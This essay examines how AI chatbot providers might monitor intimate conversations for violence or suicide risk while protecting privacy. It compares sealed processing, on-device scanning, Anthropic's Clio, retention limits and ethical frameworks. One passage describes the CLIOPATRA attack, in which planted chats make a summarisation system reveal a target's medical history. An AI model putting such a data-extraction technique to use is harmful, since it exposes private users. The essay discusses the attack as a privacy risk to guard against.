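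On November 25, 2026, Sam Altman announced that a small group of business customers had begun testing Private Inference, which isolates their data in sealed hardware while the model runs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes it as an early trial with no published price. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (2026) reports that an OpenAI employee called it a first step towards private AI for everyone and said the company was acquiring more of the necessary computing capacity. Cost and supply may explain part of the delay in offering it to everyone. ChatGPT's memory is another obstacle, because it relies on OpenAI having access to past chats.

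### Scanners that report

A provider could also use client-side scanning, which scans conversations on the user's device before encryption and sends out a report only if the scanner finds something. In August 2021, Apple announced a version that would have checked users' photos against known child abuse images before upload to its cloud storage. Apple staff would have reviewed an account after enough matches. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

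While Apple's plan was on hold, fourteen computer security experts published the best-known case against scanning on the device, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). It argues that the technique doesn't protect privacy as its supporters claim, because the scanner searches everyone's private material, without suspicion, for whatever its operators have set it to find, and reveals any match to someone else. Encryption still protects the message in transit, but by then the search has already happened.

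They add that such scanners can fail, that people can evade them, and that governments and others can abuse them. Changing the list of targets could make a scanner built to find abuse images look for political leaflets, and the phone's owner might never know. Criminals can also study a scanner on a phone to find out what it misses.

The European Commission's 2022 proposal on child sexual abuse material would have let authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. Of these, detecting grooming is the most like monitoring AI conversations, because software has to judge what an adult means by a friendly message. The European Parliament wanted to exempt encrypted messages, and in November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning.

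A good reply to Abelson and colleagues is that detection need not mean reporting. Meta's sealed classifiers examine every message, but triggering one only changes the answer the user gets. This removes most of what makes scanning surveillance, since no one else learns anything and the police can't act on it.

A scanner that reports to nobody could be made to report to the police by changing a few lines of code. A government that wanted reports would find the detection already built. Public logs of approved code could help researchers notice the change, provided that the logs work and somebody is checking them, but they couldn't stop a legislature from ordering it openly.

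OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system the company is testing that looks for misuse across related requests from a business customer. The customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns only its category and severity, while the customer gets the full alert and can share the content if it wants to appeal. However, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child abuse so that people can review them.

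In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that this kind of technology can improve safety and privacy together. It probably can for a bank, whose security staff can read the alert and work out what happened, but a person at home has no such staff. If the new mother who pictured herself dropping her baby triggered an alert, OpenAI might see only the label "violence against a child, severe". That label is more damaging than her message, which any sensible reviewer would recognise as a frightened question. To clear her name, she would have to hand over the conversation she had wanted to keep private.

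### Patterns across many chats

Anthropic's Clio lets the company study how people use Claude without having staff read individual conversations. It works in stages, which *Clio* (2024) sets out:

1. Claude reads each conversation and writes a short description of, for example, what the user asked for, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few conversations or users.
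4. Claude writes a title and summary for each group that remains, and another automated check looks for private information in the summaries.

An analyst using Clio might see that several thousand people asked for help with a break-up, but not what any of them wrote. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Clio is good at finding harms that are visible only across many conversations. It exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. Anthropic removed the accounts because the pattern broke its rules, although no single conversation did. This also shows that the company can trace a pattern back to particular accounts, so the privacy of the summaries depends partly on its restraint.

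One man planning to shoot his manager would not appear in Clio's results, because the third stage removes anyone unusual to protect people from exposure. For the same reason, Clio cannot help one suicidal user, though it could show a provider that many people are describing suicidal thoughts in a way the provider's classifier misses.

Clio may be most useful to safety monitoring as a way of finding its mistakes. Anthropic compared Clio's results with those of its classifiers and found harmless conversations that the classifiers had flagged, including job seekers asking about their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players working out damage scores. It also found harmful conversations that the classifiers had missed, some involving translation. A provider could run the same analysis on every flag its reviewers dismissed and publish the results. That would give outsiders some of the missing information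 about mistakes without showing them any chats.

The summaries can still leak private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes an attack in which someone submits carefully written chats so that the system groups them with a target's chat and repeats the target's details in the summary. In tests with invented medical conversations, an attacker who knew only the target's basic demographics and one symptom could recover their medical history in 39% of cases. The attacker needs to see the summaries, so keeping them inside the company would block most outsiders. The underlying conversations remain in Anthropic's ordinary storage, where a hacker or someone with a warrant could reach them much more directly.

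### Short retention and access logs

A provider that keeps human review can still limit how long it stores conversations and record who opens them. If flagging continued at the same rate, cutting the storage time for flagged chats from two years to 30 days would leave about one twenty-fourth as many for a hacker to steal at any moment. Police with a warrant would get a month of someone's flagged chats instead of two years' worth.

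Short retention weakens monitoring less than sealed processing does, because reviewers can still read a flagged chat and refer the user, but they lose access to older chats. The Brazilian farmer wrote to ChatGPT for about two months, so under a 30-day limit reviewers would have seen only the second half. OpenAI flagged the Tumbler Ridge account about eight months before the attack. If it had deleted everything after 30 days, it could not have re-examined the account under looser criteria. The victims' families would also have had no logs to ask for, so deletion can shield the provider from scrutiny as well as protect users' privacy.

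A preservation request can also override a deletion rule, even for temporary chats, as Christakis points out.

Businesses have pressed AI companies over data retention and won concessions, but consumers, who write the more intimate messages, have nobody to negotiate for them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, while OpenAI promised eligible customers that it would keep none. Anthropic then announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer, without Anthropic's staff having to look at the data.

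An access log records who opened a conversation, when and why, and reviewers can't alter it. Google already gives some business customers a log of when its staff access their data, and Estonia lets residents look up which officials have viewed their government records. A chatbot provider could do the same for its users. This wouldn't stop reviewers from reading conversations, but it would discourage them from doing so out of curiosity. People whose conversations were flagged and then cleared by reviewers would finally find out and be able to complain.

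Telling users immediately that a reviewer has read their messages could warn an attacker or distress someone who is suicidal. Waiting some months would mostly solve the first problem, but the second might remain, and some users might prefer never to know.

### Telling someone the user chose

Notifying a person the user has chosen is the only one of these designs that can bring someone to the user's door without involving the police. According to *When the Chat Window Watches Back*, though, OpenAI's version has trained staff read the flagged chat and, if they think it is serious, send that person a short message that doesn't reveal what the user wrote.

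A provider could let the software send the message without staff involvement. On the illustrative figures used earlier, about 57% of the flags from a scan for suicidal planning would be correct, so more than four in ten messages would alarm a sister or friend needlessly. A few of those would mean a difficult phone call for the user, and several in a row would probably lead the sister to ignore them.

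The chatbot could avoid much of this by asking first. It might write, "Would you like me to message your sister?" and send nothing unless the user agreed. People at their lowest point may refuse, so a user could also choose in advance, when feeling better, to have the message sent anyway after a certain kind of conversation.

This does almost nothing to prevent violence. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to nominate a person who would stop them, although someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might.

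### Who can still see what

The table compares each design as a provider would most naturally run it. On-device scanning has its own row because a scanner that reports is very different from a sealed processor that doesn't.

| Design | Provider's staff | Police with a warrant | Hackers | A user planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only in the reply | Could open the log, but receive no alerts | Get the stored chats | Can steal the stored chats | Gets a refusal, and nobody is warned |
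| Sealed processor, no reports | See nothing unless the user reports a message | Get nothing from the provider, but can search the phone | Must break the sealed hardware or the phone | Gets a refusal or a block, and nobody is warned |
| On-device scanner that reports | See what the scanner sends | Get the reports | Can attack or study the scanner | May be reported, or may evade the scanner |
| Patterns across chats | See group summaries | Get the stored chats | Can steal the stored chats, and perhaps extract details from summaries | Goes unnoticed unless part of a larger pattern |
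| Short retention and access logs | Read flagged chats and leave a record | Get recent chats only | Can steal fewer chats | May be referred, with less history to judge by |
| Notice to a chosen person | Read flagged chats, as OpenAI runs it | Get the stored chats | Can steal the stored chats | Probably names nobody |

A user planning violence can also avoid all of these methods by downloading an open model and running it at home, where no provider can see the conversation. Monitoring will therefore mainly catch people who aren't trying to hide, including both impulsive and innocent people.

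Some combinations do better than any single design. A sealed chatbot could store a contact's phone number inside the seal and, with the user's advance permission, send the message itself, so that a sister would learn of the danger without the company's staff finding out. It could also keep its memory on the user's phone, which Christakis and Swire think possible, and so detect some of the warning signs that build up over weeks. Neither arrangement makes the manager in the car park any safer. To protect him, someone outside the conversation would have to learn of the danger and have a reason to believe it.

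## When is it justified to monitor an intimate conversation?

A provider is justified in telling the police about a conversation when the user has named a victim and seems able to attack them. Almost every ethical approach supports this. The approaches differ on how to treat a suicidal adult or someone who confesses to an old crime, and on whether a provider may scan everyone's conversations to find the dangerous ones.

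### Four ways to decide

Defenders of near-absolute protection believe nobody else should read any writing that amounts to thinking. Their best argument is that some uses of a person's thoughts are wrong however much good they would do. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* gives the example of searching a driver's brain data for their politics or religion, which nobody could be justified in doing. If officials could weigh such searches case by case, they would eventually approve one, probably just after an attack.

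The Brazilian farmer is their hardest case because he asked ChatGPT where his urge to kill came from and also wrote that he had offered money to have his son killed. Keeping everything he wrote private would have left the boy in danger, but all of it would have to be scanned to protect only the part where he was exploring his urge.

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to someone else. If adults endanger only themselves, other people may argue or plead with them but not force them, because "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". This would support OpenAI's rule of referring adults' violent threats to the police but not their suicidal plans, since an adult usually knows more about their own life than a reviewer who has read one conversation.

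Mill thought that anyone who saw a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" could step in. But he warned that governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, since almost any freedom can help somebody commit some offence. He suggested that shops selling poisons keep a register of who bought what and why. Honest buyers would lose very little, and the police could consult the register after a death. A log of requests about lethal doses, which the provider opened only after a death, would be similar. Searching what people write about their marriages for signs of criminal intent would go much further than Mill's register.

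The hardest case for Mill is a person whose wish to die will pass. *On Liberty* allows us to pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, we may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think clearly. Many suicidal people are that agitated, so the exception might cover most of the people the principle was supposed to protect from interference.

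Mill's principle is also about compulsion, so it gives little reason to object to someone who only watches. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, discuss the philosopher Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur", who observes another person but never uses what he learns to harm them. The voyeur compels nobody, but most people would think he had done something wrong. A reviewer who reads chats out of curiosity is in much the same position.

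The voyeur is easier to condemn under contextual integrity, the theory Nissenbaum proposed in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). It defines privacy as information moving in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) lists what one has to specify to apply the theory: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and what rule governs passing it on. A doctor may send a diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer breaks the norm even if the employer does nothing with it. The theory explains how people can willingly tell a machine something and still have a complaint when a stranger reads it.

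Nissenbaum's method works less well where people expect surveillance. If everyone in a police state assumes that officers read their messages, reading them fits the prevailing norm. The method allows for this because it also involves judging whether a practice serves the purposes of the setting and wider interests such as public safety. But that judgement requires much the same weighing of interests as a proportionality test.

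Chatbots raise a further problem, because nobody has settled whether the privacy norms of a diary, a therapist or a search engine apply to them. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users about these norms. Each user rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it was for somebody to share their conversations in 30 invented cases. The cases varied in recipient, purpose, topic, country and safeguards.

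Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference to the ratings, so sharing chats to fight terrorism was rated no better than sharing them to personalise advertising. This is awkward for contextual integrity, which holds that the recipient should matter a good deal. Only the safeguards had a detectable effect, and it was small. Ratings were about four points lower when nobody had told the user, and two points lower when the chats still contained identifying details. Even with every safeguard in place and a hospital as the recipient, the estimated average was only 41. None of the cases involved a user who was about to hurt someone, and people might answer differently if one did.

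Courts that apply human rights law usually decide such questions with a proportionality test. The law must authorise the interference with privacy, and then the court considers four things:

1. Legitimate aim: whether the purpose, such as saving lives, is a proper one.
2. Suitability: whether the measure can achieve it.
3. Necessity: whether a milder measure would work as well.
4. Balance: whether the benefit outweighs the intrusion.

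The test binds states, so it would apply directly to a law that required monitoring, but only by analogy to a company's own choice. Macnish (2013), in *Just surveillance?*, derived similar conditions from just war theory, including one on who does the watching. A list published by E-International Relations also requires the correct authority. In its example, suspicion of an affair may justify monitoring by a partner but not by an employer or the state. This condition is the hardest for chatbot companies to meet, because no one chose them to police anything.

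The best argument for proportionality is that a court can apply it separately to scanning, reading and referral, and can reject a measure that doesn't work. A provider would need to produce its error rates to pass the suitability step. The hardest case is the new mother who writes that she pictures herself dropping her baby. If a reviewer weighs her embarrassment against a baby's life, the baby's life will outweigh it, as it will for every parent who writes the same thing.

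A monitoring policy should be judged as a whole, including its effects on all the harmless parents and on those who would stop asking for help, but the result depends on how many would stop, which nobody has measured. Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, objects that people who talk of balancing privacy against safety mistake a right for a value. In his view, only the person's consent or a law that society has agreed on can override the right to privacy.

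### What consent is worth

Consent does not settle the matter, even though people may share their thoughts with anyone they like. Few users read the terms, and Register and colleagues describe two reasons why even those who understand the risks may disclose more than they intended. People who find their privacy hard to manage tend to get tired and stop trying, a pattern known as privacy fatigue. People also come to trust a chatbot that talks like a person, and companies have a commercial motive to encourage that trust because it keeps people talking.

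Consent is also weaker when people give it long before the intimate conversation. Someone might accept the terms to get help with a spreadsheet, then write about an affair six months later. They agreed to let a company check how they used an office tool, and probably never considered whether a stranger should read about the affair.

Register and colleagues distinguish willing disclosure from disclosure that a company obtains through "dark patterns", which are designs that manipulate people's choices. A chatbot can answer warmly because warmth helps, without manipulating the user. But if it exaggerates its own needs so that a lonely user will reveal more, that is manipulation, and consent obtained this way counts for very little.

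A short notice about human review might be more useful than a long contract. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, people rated having their chats shared about the same whether they had been asked for consent or only informed. To be useful, though, the notice would have to appear when the conversation turned intimate, and some people would then end the chat.

Consent to monitoring means more when people have an alternative. Since Meta launched Incognito Chat, people can talk to a chatbot whose provider can't read the conversation. If users know about this option and still choose a monitored conversation, their choice is some evidence that they accept monitoring.

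Consent can't justify referrals for violence, but advance consent from suicidal adults fits Mill's principle well, because nobody is then forcing help on them.

### Is a scan that nobody follows up an intrusion?

Müller quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 2005 that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy". Elliott and Soifer defend this view. They argue that people want privacy because they care how others see them, and so choose what to reveal to whom. A neighbour's cat that watches someone go about their day doesn't threaten this, because the cat attaches no meaning to what it sees. Elliott and Soifer think AI systems are more like the cat than like its owner. On their account, a stored record that no person opens puts privacy at risk but doesn't yet reduce it. They accept that automated processing can harm people, for example by leading a lender to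 refuse them a loan, but they class this as a loss of security rather than privacy.

Müller replies with a dilemma. If a machine understands what it analyses, it breaches privacy as a person would. If it doesn't, a person has to complete the analysis, and that person breaches privacy.

The second half of Müller's argument fits referrals well, but not every scan. He was writing about the search for terrorists, where a flag that nobody examined would be useless, whereas a chatbot can display a helpline without anyone examining anything.

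Whether the first half applies depends on whether language models understand what they process. In 2009, Müller could write that almost everyone agreed computers did not, but that is much less obvious now. Unlike a cat, a language model can summarise a marriage or work out from a few hints that someone is depressed. Register and colleagues think that if understanding is enough to diminish privacy, AI may soon be able to do so directly, even without being conscious. If conscious experience is required, they think this is less likely to happen soon but still possible.

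The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, says that whether a computer or a human does the scrutinising is not the most important issue. In *The Problem With Computer Surveillance*, a book extract published by Science Friday, the security expert Bruce Schneier ridicules the US military's position that surveillance begins only when a human looks at the data. He writes that, by that definition, a man with a library has collected only the books he has read.

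In *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, Chopra (2012) calls the claim that no human is involved an "automation screen" that organisations put between themselves and the programs they run. Companies may regret relying on it. If a scan doesn't intrude because the company learns nothing from it, the company can hardly take credit for watching over its users, and if a user dies, the family will ask why nobody looked at what the scan had flagged.

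The comparison with the cat works for a scan that only changes the chatbot's reply and leaves no record. But most safety scans are like a cat that fetches its owner whenever it sees something odd, and people would behave differently around such a cat even when the owner was out. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights similarly held that the interference with privacy increases as bulk surveillance moves from collecting messages to searching them automatically to having an analyst read them.

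Müller also argues that a program's suspicion isn't enough to justify a person in looking further, because most of the people it picks out are innocent. This point matters more for chatbots than his dilemma does. On the illustrative figures used earlier, even the strictest scan would be right about only 3% of the users it flagged. By his standard, human review would need better grounds than a single flag, such as several flags on one account or a second, more careful automated check. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) concludes that large-scale data analysis has since made privacy problems worse and the remedies less effective.

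### Four conversations

Four hypothetical people write to the same chatbot. A widower writes that he has been saving up his pills and plans to take them after his daughter's wedding in June. A teaching assistant describes at length, and with some pleasure, a fantasy of pushing her head teacher down the stairs, and adds that she would never do it. A man writes that he has bought a pistol and that his former business partner leaves the gym at seven on Fridays. A driver writes that eleven years ago, while drunk, he hit and killed a cyclist and drove off.

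| | Near-absolute protection | Mill's harm principle | Contextual integrity | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widower | Help within the chat only | Persuade him, but don't force him unless he can't think clearly | Depends on whether the chat is more like therapy or a diary | A helpline, then perhaps a call from a crisis worker |
| Teaching assistant | Nobody reads it | Leave her alone | Leave her alone | An automated reply at most |
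| Man with the pistol | Refer him, if threats fall outside the protection | Refer him | Refer him | Refer him, and send only what the police need |
| Driver | Nobody may use it against him | Referral is permissible | Keep his secret, as a therapist would | Don't search for old crimes, but allow warrants |

The approaches agree most about the teaching assistant and the man with the pistol. The man's case justifies an urgent check, but even then it doesn't justify treating him as guilty, because what people tell a chatbot may be false. The Florida analyst told ChatGPT about guns that, according to his lawyer, he never owned.

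But this agreement only covers what a provider should do once it knows about a threat. Mill's bystander happens to see someone preparing a crime, and Mill didn't suggest searching every house for such people. A friend or therapist hears a threat because somebody chose to tell them. Strict defenders of freedom of thought would forbid the scan that finds the man with the pistol. Proportionality could permit the scan, but only if it caught enough dangerous people and exposed few harmless people's messages to a reader. To leave the teaching assistant alone, a provider would also need a high threshold for flagging messages, because hers contains a victim, a place and a method.

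The approaches disagree more about the widower. He isn't agitated, and he has a date in mind, so Mill's exception for people who can't think clearly may not cover him. A psychiatrist might answer that depression has distorted his judgement without making him look confused. Under contextual integrity, much depends on what he thinks he is talking to. If he thinks it is something like a therapist, he should expect it to break confidence when his life is in danger.

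Register and colleagues point out that an AI therapist could report people too readily or not readily enough. Patients who can't tell which mistake theirs tends to make may tell it less. Under proportionality, calling the police would be hard to justify while a milder step remained. He has given the provider until June, so there is time for a crisis worker to phone him.

These principles divide differently over the driver's confession because the harm is in the past. Mill regarded detecting and punishing crime as a proper job of government, so his principle permits a referral, though it doesn't require one. Therapists, lawyers and priests generally keep such secrets, which, under contextual integrity, is a strong reason for a provider to do the same. Under proportionality, solving a death is a legitimate aim, but scanning everyone's confessions for old crimes would be an extreme way to pursue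 it when police can get a warrant for a suspect's account.

The answer changes if someone else is in prison for the crime. Two Chicago lawyers kept a client's confession to murder secret for 26 years while another man, Alton Logan, was in prison for it. They revealed it in 2008, after the client died, as he had agreed they could. A reviewer who came across such a confession could stop a harm that was still going on. Mill would readily accept disclosure here. The priest's rule, which contextual integrity might otherwise recommend for the driver, looks very hard to defend in this case.

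### Who bears the mistakes

Mill excluded children from his harm principle because they still need other people to look after them. This supports telling someone who will look after the child. That person may not be a parent and will seldom be a police officer. Elliott and Soifer think people come to understand themselves partly by choosing what to show others and seeing how others react. Teenagers do this more than anyone, so a reviewer is more likely to mistake a persona that a teenager is trying out for a plan.

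Some mental illnesses lead people to write the kind of messages that monitoring looks for. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone and repeatedly ask for reassurance. A system that looks for warning signs over time could classify this symptom as escalation. A man with paranoid delusions may write that he has to defend himself against his neighbours. If officers come to his door because a company was reading his messages, the visit will confirm part of his delusion.

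Error rates may also vary with how people write. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that software trained to detect offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. Current models are much better at reading context, but providers haven't published error rates by group. A mistaken welfare check may also be more dangerous for Black users, since US police kill Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans.

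For users under repressive governments, even an accurate report can be unjust. Sex between people of the same sex is a crime in more than sixty countries, so a rule that let providers report past crimes there would cover a young man who wrote about his boyfriend. The EFF notes that people might also ask a chatbot how to get abortion pills or protect themselves at a protest. Christakis warns of the "reverse-prompt warrant", which would identify chatbot users by their prompts, as keyword warrants already identify people by their online searches. A company can refuse to volunteer such conversations, but it may not be able to refuse a court order, so the safest policy for these users is not to keep logs.

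Companies bear little of the harm from a mistaken report. Luke Neilson, whose organisation campaigns against Canada's Bill C-34, argues in the *Epoch Times* that vague duties and large penalties will push companies to send false alarms to the police out of caution. He may overstate the pressure, since the bill doesn't require companies to report anyone.

### People who never agreed to the risk

The business partner hasn't accepted any terms of service, and he gets nothing from the other man's freedom to write in private. Human rights law gives his interest weight. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. That duty falls on the state, not on companies, but it would do little to protect people if whoever held the evidence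 never passed it on.

The claim to be protected by monitoring is strongest when the person in danger is identifiable. Someone who might be in danger from an unknown user has a weaker claim to have a company read a million strangers' conversations, partly because some of those strangers are in danger too. A woman who asks a chatbot how to escape an abusive husband needs her messages to stay private, but she might also be safer if the provider noticed her husband's. If she had to choose one rule for both of them, she might well accept automated scanning with a strict test for human reading, and reject a loose test that could expose her plans to leave.

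Even under a law that kept the messages out of court, the police could help protect the business partner by warning him or finding out whether there is a pistol.
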